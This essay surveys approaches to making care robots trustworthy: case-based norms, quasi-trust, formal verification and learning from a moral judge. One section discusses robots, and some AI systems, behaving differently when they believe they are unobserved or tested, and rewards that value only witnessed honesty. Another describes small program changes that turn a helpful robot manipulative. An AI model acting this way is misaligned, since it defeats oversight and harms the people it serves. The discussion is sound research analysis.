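Social norms are hard to program. Kuipers points out that a robot must sometimes apply them instantly, in situations too varied for any short list of rules, and must keep learning. He thinks no single ethical theory meets all these demands, so he combines three.

His basic unit of moral knowledge is a *case*, written ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩, where S is a situation, A is the action someone took in it, S′ is the resulting situation, and v is a moral evaluation such as "good" or "bad". Suppose a robot comes across two people in conflict. It retrieves one case in which two people fought and one killed the other, which was bad, and another in which two people argued and reached an agreement, which was good. It should try to bring about an agreement and avoid a killing, perhaps by first calming the quarrel.

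Cases vary in detail. A robot's memory of a fight has a lot of detail, the story of Cain and Abel has much less, and "Thou shalt not kill" has almost none. A less detailed case applies to more situations but is less useful for distinguishing those that call for different responses, such as murder and self-defence.

The robot uses its cases at several speeds:

- In the moment, it finds similar cases and adapts their actions to the present situation. This resembles virtue ethics, which holds that people learn to act well through experience and practice.
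- Afterwards, it works out whether the consequences were good, as a utilitarian would, and stores the result as a new case.
- Over a longer period, it condenses groups of similar cases into rules that require or forbid certain actions, as in deontology, the ethics of duty.

Kuipers also wants the robot to explain its decisions, so that people can correct it and it can pick up the norms they share.

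For the medication robot, one case might record that a patient refused his pills, the robot asked why, he said they made him sick, and the doctor changed the prescription. When another patient pushes his pills away with a grimace, the robot could retrieve this case and ask him why. The Andersons' robot has no record of grimaces, so it might miss this reason to ask.

This flexibility has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what makes two situations alike, and a grimace might mean nausea or just dislike of the robot. If the robot keeps learning, a patient can't be sure that it will treat next month's refusal the way it treated this month's. The architecture was also only a sketch. Kuipers leaves open how a robot would learn a concept like self-defence, and whether describing the situation before and after an action is enough to judge it.

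### How everyday conduct could earn trust

People often ask what a self-driving car should do if it must either hit a pedestrian or crash and harm its passengers, a problem Kuipers calls the Deadly Dilemma. Either answer seems to ruin trust, since the public will not want cars on the road that choose to kill pedestrians, and nobody will want to buy a car that might choose to harm its owner.

Kuipers answers that such dilemmas are extremely rare, while near misses, where a third option exists, are much more common. A car can learn from a near miss by looking for an earlier, "upstream" moment when a different choice would have avoided the danger. For example, a good driver slows down when a ball bounces out from between parked cars, because a child may be chasing it. If a car does face what looks like a Deadly Dilemma, *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* recommends braking at once and steering to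 reduce the risk of injury, without choosing anyone as a target. The car then follows two norms Kuipers proposes: a robot should never deliberately harm a human, and it should be no more likely than a skilled and alert human to harm one by accident.

In ordinary traffic, the car can earn trust by obeying the law, taking turns and signalling its intentions to pedestrians. If cars share the same ethical knowledge, one car's conduct, good or bad, is also evidence about whether to trust the others. However, if each car keeps learning from its own experience, the cars gradually become less alike.

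The medication robot could likewise build a record before any serious conflict. It might notice on Monday that a patient has left half his breakfast with his pills, and ask about it that day rather than on Thursday, when he has missed three doses and it must choose between his health and his autonomy. Patients could also see whether it knocks before coming in and keeps its word about when it will call the doctor.

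A robot's record of keeping social norms may reveal little about how it would handle a dilemma. The best part of Kuipers's argument is that a robot that often spots trouble early will probably face fewer dilemmas. But a robot that knocks on doors politely may still have a poor principle for deciding when to override a refusal. Its good manners are no evidence about that principle, except perhaps as a sign that its makers took care over the rest of the robot too.

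Kuipers was cautious about the AI systems of 2023. In *AI and Society*, he compares trusting an AI's decisions to trusting a climbing rope, since both depend on reliable performance by a single fixed standard. He expects that as AI systems make subtler judgments, people will assess them more the way they assess each other, by their ability, benevolence and integrity.

### Trust that grows within social relations

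Kuipers thinks people come to trust a robot after seeing how it behaves. Mark Coeckelbergh thinks this is only one way trust arises. In the approach he calls *contractarian-individualist*, separate individuals assess each other and then decide whether to trust. He favours a *phenomenological-social* approach, which begins with people's experience of living among others. In this approach, trust is already present in social relations, and people often trust without having chosen to. For example, a patient who has lived with a robot for a year may have grown used to its arriving at ten without ever deciding to trust it.

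According to Coeckelbergh, trust between people presupposes that they can use language to make promises and voice expectations, that they are free, and that they already stand in some social relation. Because they are free, nobody can force one person to trust another, and the person trusted could misuse that trust. Robots are not free in this sense and do not use language as people do, but they can appear to meet these conditions. Coeckelbergh uses the term *quasi-trust*, or virtual trust, for the trust that people place in a robot because it appears to be a social partner who speaks and chooses. A robot gains this trust by playing its part in social life well, regardless of what goes on inside it.

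Many robots do not look or sound like a social partner, and Coeckelbergh suggests other criteria for them. One can ask:

- whether the robot does its job;
- whether it acts on its own and interacts with people well enough to count as an artificial agent;
- whether a social relation has grown up around it;
- how living with it changes people's understanding of themselves.

For medication, the last criterion might mean asking whether a patient comes to see himself as someone who manages his own illness or someone a machine looks after.

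He thinks that culture affects how people apply all these criteria. Societies differ over whether they want robots in elderly care, how people express a promise, and how much they already treat robots as part of social life. Where people prize individual freedom, it may be harder for a robot to appear free. He offers these as hypotheses for researchers to test.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot and say what made it seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. This fits Coeckelbergh's emphasis on social performance. In a second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, they varied how humanlike the chatbot was. The more humanlike design made it seem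 more human overall, but a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. So a humanlike manner does not automatically produce quasi-trust.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared Japan with the United States using a trust game. The first player could either secure 30 for each player or risk getting nothing by relying on the second player to be fair. Nearly the same share of people took the risk with an AI in both countries, 79% in Japan and 78% in the United States. When the AI had trusted them, 56% of people in Japan repaid it with a fair split, compared with 34% in the United States. In the United States, 75% repaid a human who had trusted them. Americans who exploited the AI also reported much less guilt than Japanese participants who did, 0.7 against 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6.

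In this experiment, culture affected how people treated a trusting machine, but not how readily they trusted one. The experiment also raises a problem for Kuipers. Norms between people work partly because both sides keep them, but many people apparently feel free to take advantage of a machine that keeps them. A robot on a ward may have to keep treating patients fairly even when they take advantage of it.

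Quasi-trust also does little to show when trust is justified, since a charming robot may still have a wrong harm setting. Coeckelbergh partly answers this worry by recommending that designers adjust robots' appearance and people's expectations. For example, a robot that can't tell nausea from stubbornness should not sound like an experienced nurse.

### Whether a robot keeps norms when nobody is watching

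A robot might keep norms only while someone is watching. Its good conduct would then show only that it benefits from behaving well in public, as Potter's sexist employer does.

Suppose that in a repeated trust game, half of all robots always return the money and the other half return it only when that pays. If another round is very likely, both kinds return 15 every time, and after a hundred rounds an observer still cannot tell which kind a robot is. The observer would learn much more from one round that the robot knows is the last, provided the robot does not suspect that anyone is checking. Some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test, so this condition can be hard to meet.

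One reply is that a robot can't take advantage of being unobserved unless it can tell whether anyone is watching, and the Andersons' robot can't. The risk is greater for Kuipers's robot because it learns from evaluated cases. If nurses evaluate only what they see, a harm that nobody notices will never be labeled "bad", and the robot may come to behave worse at night without any intention to deceive. The hospital could reduce this risk by reviewing a random sample of the robot's unobserved decisions and asking patients about them.

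Changing the utility also helps, if designers are careful about what they reward. *Trust and Cooperation* proposes a reward for a player's "demonstrated trustworthiness". If engineers took this to mean trustworthiness that someone had witnessed, the robot would gain nothing from being honest in private. The reward, or better still the rule, has to apply to the conduct itself, whether or not anyone sees it. Observers can't tell from a robot's public behaviour alone whether it works that way.

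### Unjust and disputed norms

A robot can also follow norms faithfully and still do wrong if the norms are unjust. Kuipers gives the example of a health insurance company's model that used the cost of treatment to estimate how severe a disease was. Minority patients had received less treatment for equally severe disease, so the model rated their illnesses as milder. A medication robot that learned from a ward where staff tended to dismiss some patients' complaints could pick up the same habit, and most of the staff would consider its behavior normal.

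Kuipers's theory makes this hard to avoid, since it explains norms by what they do for a society. Norms of dress and speech help people recognise and trust fellow members, but he acknowledges that they also encourage discrimination against everyone else, and that a strong and trusting society may treat outsiders badly. And if norms are judged by whether they help a society survive and succeed, it is not obvious why it should spend much on a dying patient who can contribute nothing more. Kuipers replies that people take risks for a community, in hunting or war for instance, partly because they trust it to look after them when they can no longer contribute. This is a good reason for a society to care for its members, but it gives only weak support for caring for strangers.

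Kuipers cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who rejects the claim that cooperation is all there is to morality and calls it the "Cooperation Dogma." Kuipers does not make that claim either, so he can allow that some norms are wrong even though they help a society cooperate. He also observes that norms change as people explain their conduct to one another and others take up a new view. A robot that gives its reasons could contribute to this change, because a patient who hears that the robot doubted his pain based on past cases can object to that reason.

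This reply is sensible, but it means that keeping local norms is not enough to make a robot trustworthy. People whom a norm disadvantages need to be able to challenge it, and the robot needs some fixed limits, such as Kuipers's own rule against deliberate harm, that a ward's customs cannot override.

Disputed norms are probably the more common difficulty. Kuipers sets aside differences between societies in his 2018 article, though he later notes that everyone belongs to several overlapping ones, such as a family, a church and a profession, and must choose when their norms conflict. Suppose a father has told the robot not to say whether he has taken his pills, and his daughter asks it. In her family, children look after their parents' treatment, while the hospital leaves such matters to any competent patient. The robot can't follow both norms, and behaving well in other situations won't determine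 which one it should follow. But the hospital can decide this beforehand and have the robot tell the father and daughter on the first day, so that he knows what he can safely confide and she knows that she will have to ask him.

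## The view that trust needs written principles and a proof

Suppose a hospital decides that its medication robot will never tell a patient's daughter whether her father has taken his pills. She and her father still have to take the hospital's word that the program follows this rule in every conversation. Some computer scientists think nobody should have to take this on trust. They want engineers to write the robot's principles as a *specification*, a statement of what it must and must not do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. Engineers would then use *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that the program, or a model of it, meets the specification.

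### The case for writing principles down

Alaieri and Vellino think that people need repeated good experiences with a robot's decisions before they can trust it, but that experience is not enough, because a right decision can look wrong. They imagine a robot that compares more options and consequences than any person could, and picks the best. An onlooker who can't follow the calculation may conclude that the robot acted unethically, and without an explanation he has no grounds for trusting it. They compare this robot to AlphaGo, a Go program that learned from many human games. Even its developers struggled to explain some of its brilliant moves and mistakes against the champion Lee Sedol. A robot that follows written rules can at least report which rule it applied.

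Written principles also let people object in advance. If a patient reads that the robot will email his doctor whenever a missed dose would do serious harm, he can complain on the first day instead of learning about the rule from his doctor.

A proof covers more situations than testing can. If the robot's decision depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient is awake and whether he has already refused twice, it could face 2²⁰ possible situations, or just over a million. A thousand tests cover about one in a thousand of these, while a proof covers them all, including those nobody would have thought to test.

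An inspector who reads the program can also see if any of the robot's decisions depend on whether it is being watched, which nobody can tell from how it behaves in public.

### The ethical governor

Most researchers credit the first program for ethical machine reasoning to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues, according to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Arkin's team designed an *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons. It is a separate module that intercepts the commands of the weapon's planning software. When a command involves lethal force, the governor works as follows:

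1. It gathers evidence about the situation and puts it into logical form.
2. It checks the evidence against a list of prohibitions and obligations, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. If the attack would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet, it vetoes the attack.
4. Otherwise it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to succeed with the least harm to bystanders.

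In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) see two advantages in giving a robot a separate ethical layer. The layer can stop a bad action just before the robot performs it, and engineers can examine and verify the layer without analysing the rest of the robot.

The governor's decisions are only as reliable as the information it receives. Arkin's team assumed that the weapon could accurately tell targets from bystanders despite the uncertainty of combat, and in their case studies they supplied this information to the program themselves. This is a large assumption, since soldiers often confuse the two.

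Arkin later adapted the design to health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss the usual signs of what they feel and may treat them worse. The new governor monitors conversations between the two for cues such as raised voices, and steps in with a remark or a gesture. Like any robot that looks after people, it has to start actions as well as veto them, because a patient can also come to harm when a robot does nothing.

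### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that takes the harm of doing nothing into account. Its *consequence engine* is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controls and contains a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Every half second, the engine simulates about 30 actions the robot could take next and predicts what would happen over the following ten seconds. It scores the danger of each outcome for the robot and for the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. It then applies a rule:

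- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself.
- If not, the robot must take the action that is least dangerous for the person.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
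| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still. Under the rule, the robot turns right because 4 is the lowest number in the person's column, so it bumps into her to keep her out of the hole. This resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would consider such a robot ethical.

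### One person in danger, then two

They tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software, and other e-pucks played the people. A camera system tracked every robot's position, so the ethical robot did not have to find anyone itself.

In the first trial the robot was alone, and it steered around the hole every time. In the second, one "person" headed for the hole, and the robot intercepted it in every run. Winfield and colleagues give the number of runs only for the third trial, in which two "people" set off towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

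The 14 failures are surprising because the robot had time to rescue one of the two people. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that the robot "dithers". It set off towards one person, but half a second later the engine ran again and sent it towards the other. It went back and forth until it could reach neither. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

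A proof that the robot always takes the least dangerous action would not have ruled out these failures. The engine's rule covers only the next action, so each change of direction could be correct by the rule even though the sequence let two people fall. The robot would probably have avoided most of the failures if it had picked one person at random and stayed with that person until the danger was over, but somebody has to think of that requirement before anyone can prove that the robot meets it.

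### Agents with beliefs and plans

To make a robot's choices easier to verify, Dennis and Fisher write the part that makes decisions as a *rational agent*, a program that stores goals, beliefs about the world, and the plans it is carrying out. A belief here is an entry in memory, such as "the dose is due", and implies nothing about consciousness. The programmer writes rules that connect beliefs and goals to plans, for example "if the dose is due and the patient is awake, remind him". Anyone who wants to know why the agent did something can look up the beliefs it held and the rule it followed.

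One such agent, called ETHAN, makes decisions for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. The aircraft's planning software proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. The agent then ranks the plans using a written *ethical policy* that specifies which violations are worse than others.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft making an emergency landing under a policy that ranks harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft may be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with overhead power lines or in a field full of people. It should choose the empty field if there is one, and the field full of people only if there is nothing else. The road and the power lines both put only property at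 risk, so anyone who thinks one is worse than the other has to add this to the policy.

### How model checking works

Researchers usually verify such agents by *model checking*, an automatic search through every state that a model of the system can reach. In the landing example, each of the four sites may or may not be available, which gives 15 combinations with at least one site to land on. The model checker runs the agent through all of them and reports the steps that led to any wrong choice. If it finds no wrong choice, there is none in the model.

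Some model checkers examine the agent's code instead of a separate description of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends this, because engineers then check the same program the robot will run.

The engineers have to state what counts as a wrong choice, and they do so in *temporal logic*, which is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. The symbol □ means "always". The following property, in slightly simplified notation, concerns a consequence engine that chooses between four actions, a₁ to a₄:

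□ ( B selected(a₁) ∧ B falls(a₁) → B falls(a₂) ∧ B falls(a₃) ∧ B falls(a₄) )

Here B means "the engine believes that", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The expression falls(a₁) means that the person will fall into the hole if the robot does a₁. The whole formula means that if the engine has selected a₁ and believes the person will then fall, it also believes the person would fall whichever of the other three actions the robot took. In other words, the robot never lets someone fall if it believes it could prevent this.

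Such a translation lets patients and nurses judge whether the engineers have proved what they care about. Other researchers use logics with built-in moral terms. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse how the drone behaves as its circumstances change.

### What the proofs established

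Model checking requires a finite number of states, but a real floor has infinitely many positions. So Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as an agent program and put it in a much simpler world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

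They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because people did fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot. They did prove the weaker claim that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that person, then as far as the robot could tell, the person did not fall in.

This held for both people, even when they moved at the same time and the robot would be expected to abandon one of them. In those cases the hole always blocked its path to the second person, so the condition about a safe path was not met. Dennis and colleagues calculated that the first person never fell in, but the second did about 72% of the time. This happened because the robot began by moving to a far corner, close to its goal. They attribute this to their crude grid, and it does not show how a physical robot would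 behave. Still, a patient who heard only the theorem would be unlikely to guess that the second person usually fell in.

They also verified the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any mix of four bad outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 possible mixes for each action and 65,536 combinations for all four. The model checker covered every combination and confirmed that the engine applied the priorities its designers intended. The property about falling held, and the engine selected an action that would make the robot fall only when every alternative would make the person fall or collide with something, or make the robot fall too.

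The best-known result of this kind comes from earlier work on aircraft by Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues. They proved that their agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and that when every plan violates some principle, it chooses the least unethical. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper reports a similar proof for a robot governed by Asimov's laws. This robot chooses a task that breaks the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other available task would break the first or second.

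Which plan is "least unethical" depends on the plans available to the agent. If the planning software proposes three bad plans and overlooks a good one, the agent will pick the best of the three, and the proof will still hold. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher reported that researchers at Bristol were working on an ethical layer that requests more options when the available ones are not good enough. This would help, but something would still have to generate those options.

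### False beliefs and simplified worlds

All these proofs concern what the agent believes. If a camera fails to detect a person near the hole, the robot can drive past and let her fall without violating any property its engineers have proved. Similarly, a proof that the medication robot applies its principle correctly holds even if the doctor has typed in the wrong harm setting.

Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey suggests that researchers have neglected this part of the problem. In the case studies they review, the systems either gather evidence in very simple ways or receive it ready-made. Dennis and Fisher add that a simulator can predict a collision but is little use for predicting risks to someone's free will and autonomy. This gap is serious for care robots, because whether a third reminder helps or pesters depends on the patient, and nobody can simulate the patient's feelings about it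 as reliably as the path of a small wheeled robot.

A model can also leave out things that matter. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) uses the term *reality gap* for the difference between the world engineers modelled and the one where the robot works. The e-puck's model of its surroundings was fixed in advance, so the robot could not have responded to a second hole dug later.

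Simple models are still very good at finding faults. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which 32 of 33 bugs found in a robot's field trials also appeared in a crude simulation. But finding no faults in a crude model is weaker evidence that the real robot has none. Luckcuck also discusses software that compares a running robot's behaviour with its specification. In a hospital, such a monitor could call a nurse as soon as the ward no longer matched the model.

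Components that learn from data are harder to verify. A person can read a rule about waking patients, but a neural network that recognises sleeping patients consists of a great many numbers that mean nothing individually. Engineers can check some properties of the network, such as whether it could give different labels to two pictures that look the same to a person. Luckcuck recommends using learned components for tasks such as vision and explicit rules for important decisions, and designing the system so that a mistake in one part does not spread to the rest.

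This is sensible advice, but the rules cannot always be separated neatly from the learned component. If a patient does not answer, the right response depends on whether he is asleep, unconscious or ignoring the robot. Even if the rules for each case are flawless, the robot relies on its learned component to determine which of them applies.

### Duties that conflict

A proof also can't settle which duty should prevail when two conflict. The engine that Dennis and colleagues verified always puts people before robots. They acknowledge that their language can't express a sensible exception, such as allowing a robot to come a little too close to someone if it would otherwise be destroyed. The engine also gives each outcome the same severity in every context. They expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, where a duty to respect privacy often conflicts with a duty to report a problem.

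Some dilemmas have no agreed answer, but engineers can still prove that a robot applies the ranking its makers have published. A patient who disagrees with the ranking then at least knows what it is and that the robot will follow it.

### When the specification is wrong

Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper gives an example of a specification that looked right but was not. They and their colleagues had programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect. This principle from Catholic theology permits an action with both good and bad consequences only if the agent intends some good and no harm, the good outweighs the harm, and the harm is not the means to the good.

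The home could switch on the lights and try to evacuate the people inside. The developers gave a value of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses electricity, and +10 to people being safe. They expected that if a fire broke out in the dark, the home would switch on the lights and start an evacuation, for a total of +9. But it did not evacuate anyone. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety, and the doctrine forbade using a means with a negative value.

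The developers could not at first agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on. The lights themselves would then no longer count as bad, and the home could use them to get people out.

A medication robot that followed the same doctrine might refuse to wake a patient for an urgent dose if its makers had given disturbed sleep a small negative value. Each part of such a specification sounds reasonable, so doctors and patients asked to approve it could easily miss the problem. Dennis and Fisher conclude that such approval is not enough. They recommend proving that the program applies its rules correctly and checking the rules themselves in scenarios where people agree on the answer. They tried to verify that the smart home always evacuates people in a fire, day or night, whatever else is going on.

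Engineers call the first kind of check *verification* and the second *validation*. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who summed up verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Validation has some of the same weakness as testing, because it can reveal a bad rule only if someone thinks of a scenario where the rule goes wrong.

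*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies both checks to a care robot whose patient refuses his medicine. It uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement such as "the illness is severe" can be partly true, for instance to a degree of 0.8. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, then uses these ratings to classify the risk of physical harm as low, medium or high. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high.

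For verification, Dyoub and Lisi wrote these instructions as twelve simple rules and looked for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules. They found none. They then compared the rules with a standard drawn up with experts, and found that the robot took no account of the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After adding this factor, they ran two numerical checks:

- In the first, the illness was severe to a degree of 0.9 and the patient's mental condition was bad to a degree of 0.8. The method takes the lower number and multiplies it by 0.9, the confidence that the experts placed in the rule. The result for "high risk" was 0.72, just above the 0.7 that the experts required.
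- In the second, the illness was moderately severe, the patient's mental condition was good, and the long-term consequences were moderate. The experts expected "try again later" to score more than 0.7, but it scored only 0.64.

So the rules had no structural fault, but they were missing an ethical factor and still disagreed with the experts after the repair. The method deserves credit for exposing both problems, but it can't expose a mistake that the experts share. Under these rules, a severe illness and a good mental condition add up to medium risk, so the robot will ask again later. It would therefore go back even to the patient in MedEthEx's training case whose religious refusal the ethicists accepted. Neither the robot's rules nor the experts' standard includes the patient's reasons.

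### Why no algorithm can check every program

No program can correctly tell, for every possible robot, from the robot's code whether it will always keep its principles. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

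The underlying reason is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always determine this correctly. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the checker outputs yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the checker outputs no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong in this case, so no checker can be correct for every program.

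The same difficulty arises for ethical principles. For any program P, we could build a robot that runs the first *n* steps of P on day *n* and keeps a patient's secret unless P has stopped by then, in which case it tells his daughter. The robot will reveal the secret if and only if P eventually stops. An algorithm that could determine, for every robot, whether it will keep its patient's secrets could therefore solve the halting problem.

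*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses a similar construction in a story about a railway. A villain who seems to have repented delivers software for controlling a switch and lets everyone read the code. A robot guard has to release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever direct a train at workers on the track. The code always determines the right answer, but no algorithm can find that answer in every case, even if the software always finishes its calculations quickly.

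The result rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Many particular programs are still easy to check. A program without loops or backward jumps always stops, and so does the consequence engine's search through 65,536 combinations. Every real robot has limited memory, so in principle a search through all its states would end too. But a single megabyte has 2 to the power of eight million possible states, far too many to search. In practice, engineers therefore have to keep the part that makes ethical decisions small, which is another reason to put it in a separate layer.

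The guard also has a harder job than a hospital. It must reach the right verdict on whatever code it receives, because it would be wrong to detain an innocent engineer. A hospital wrongs nobody by turning down a robot that nobody has been able to verify, even if the robot might be safe. It can also leave the work of verification to the manufacturer. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the program, and a proof that a computer can check. Finding such a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is routine because the computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

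Englert and colleagues also fear that governments will use the theorem to excuse a robot's war crime as a mathematically unavoidable error. This would be a poor excuse, because the theorem does not force anyone to use a robot whose program they have failed to verify.

### Altered robots

A proof applies only to the program that the engineers verified, and someone may change that program later. For *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built a humanoid robot that helped a partner, a second robot standing in for a person, choose correctly in a simple game. The robot predicted where its partner was heading and waved its arms if this was the wrong choice. A very small change to the program made the robot compete with its partner for the reward, and another made it steer its partner towards losing.

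They argue that this danger comes with the ability to help, because a useful robot has to predict what people will do and know what they want, and it can use that knowledge against them. A medication robot that knows when a patient is most likely to give in to a reminder would also know when to sell him something.

As a safeguard, the robot could confirm its rules with a secure server and shut down if they did not match. Vanderelst and Winfield think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined manufacturer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering. Even a well-intentioned software update produces a program that the old proof may not cover.

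In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield writes that he used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. He now seriously doubts whether driverless cars and other robots that people's safety depends on should make ethical decisions at all, because someone might tamper with their ethics. Winfield (2025) observed in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that no ethical robots were in real-world use, so the question was still mostly about the future.

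His doubts seem to matter more for some robots than for others. Leaving ethical rules out of a car removes only part of the danger, because the car is still a heavy machine that an attacker could use against people. The case for leaving them out is stronger for a robot whose main power over people would come from what it knows about them. A hospital that wants only reminders could buy a pillbox with a buzzer, which has no model of the patient for anyone to misuse.

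## The view that a robot can learn to be morally reliable

A hospital may want its robot to bring patients their pills and clear away what they leave, as well as remind them to take the pills. It can't write a rule for every situation that might arise. One patient might leave a tablet on a low table where a visiting grandchild can reach it, and another might ask the robot to fetch an extra dose for the man in the next bed. A nurse would see the problem in both cases, but the people who wrote the robot's specification may have thought of neither. Some researchers therefore want robots to learn moral judgement from examples, feedback or general rules in ordinary language, and to apply it in situations nobody anticipated.

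On this view, a robot deserves trust if it is reliably competent and willing. Competence means judging correctly what it ought to do. Willingness, in a machine, means only that it acts on that judgement every time. Neither has to be proved by formal verification. People trust a good nurse for much the same reasons, even though nobody could write down everything she knows.

### How a moral judge teaches a robot

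*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. Engineers could teach it morals by rewarding good deeds and penalising bad ones, but this would be as sensitive to the chosen numbers as Kuipers's bonuses and penalties, and a small change in the surroundings could change which of two duties the robot follows. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, avoids this by building on the design in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024). The robot keeps its moral reasons in a separate module, as a ranked list of rules, and rewards only teach it how to carry out what those reasons require.

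Dargasz tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge over a river. People also use the bridge, and the robot might push them off if it bumps into them. Others fall in from the bank, and nobody can get out of the water without the robot's help.

At first the robot has no moral rules. A *moral judge*, which could be a person or a committee, watches it and corrects it when it does wrong. Each correction names the obligation that the robot should have met and the fact that was the reason for it. The robot might learn as follows:

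1. It walks past someone in the water. The judge's correction is "rescue, because a person is in the water", and the robot adds this as a rule.
2. It knocks someone off the bridge and learns in the same way not to push people.
3. Someone is drowning while someone else blocks the bridge. The robot can't obey both rules and has no ranking, so it picks one at random, and waits.
4. The judge repeats the correction about rescuing. The robot already has this rule, so it records that rescuing outranks not pushing. It applies this ranking whenever the two conflict again.

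A prohibition, such as the one on pushing, limits the robot through a *shield*. The robot estimates which possible moves would break the prohibition, removes them, and picks whichever remaining move best serves the delivery. For example, when it is next to someone on the bridge, it might remove the move "down" and keep the other five. If several prohibitions apply, it may make only the moves that all of them allow. When the robot has a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a separately trained network instead takes control and steers it until the person is out of the water.

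Dargasz accepts that trustworthiness normally involves a motive, which robots lack, and proposes a version for machines that doesn't require a motive. In this version, the robot is competent because it always responds to the same morally relevant facts in the same way. It is willing, in a sense, because its design binds it to its conclusions. People can also look up which reasons it applied. Dargasz concludes that the robot is morally trustworthy if its reasoning is sound.

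Nurses could correct a medication robot in this way without knowing how to program. But the robot may learn more from a correction than the nurse meant. Under Dargasz's procedure, it ranks the reason she gives above every reason it was acting on at the time, including those unrelated to the mistake. Suppose it accepted a confused patient's refusal of insulin while also keeping quiet so that another patient could sleep. If a nurse corrects it for accepting the refusal, it will also rank danger to health above other patients' sleep, even though she never mentioned sleep. And since the procedure only adds rankings, if two nurses corrected the same choice in opposite directions, the robot would rank each nurse's reason above the other's.

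### Results on a small bridge

The main test used a seven-by-seven grid. After 100 practice runs with the judge, the robot made 1,000 test runs. It delivered the parcel every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody ended up in the water. Its two duties conflicted 44 times, and each time it pushed someone off the bridge, as the judge had taught it to.

The judge in these experiments was a program that already contained both rules and their ranking. The results are therefore good evidence that the robot can learn a judge's ranking, but the experiments didn't test whether that ranking is right. Dargasz defends it for a judge who can't tell how long a person will stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push somebody in. Many people would still object to being knocked into a river so that a robot could reach someone else sooner. Dargasz grants that the quality of the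 robot's reasoning depends on the judge, and doubts that public opinion would be a good judge. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and giving the robot some widely accepted reasons to start with.

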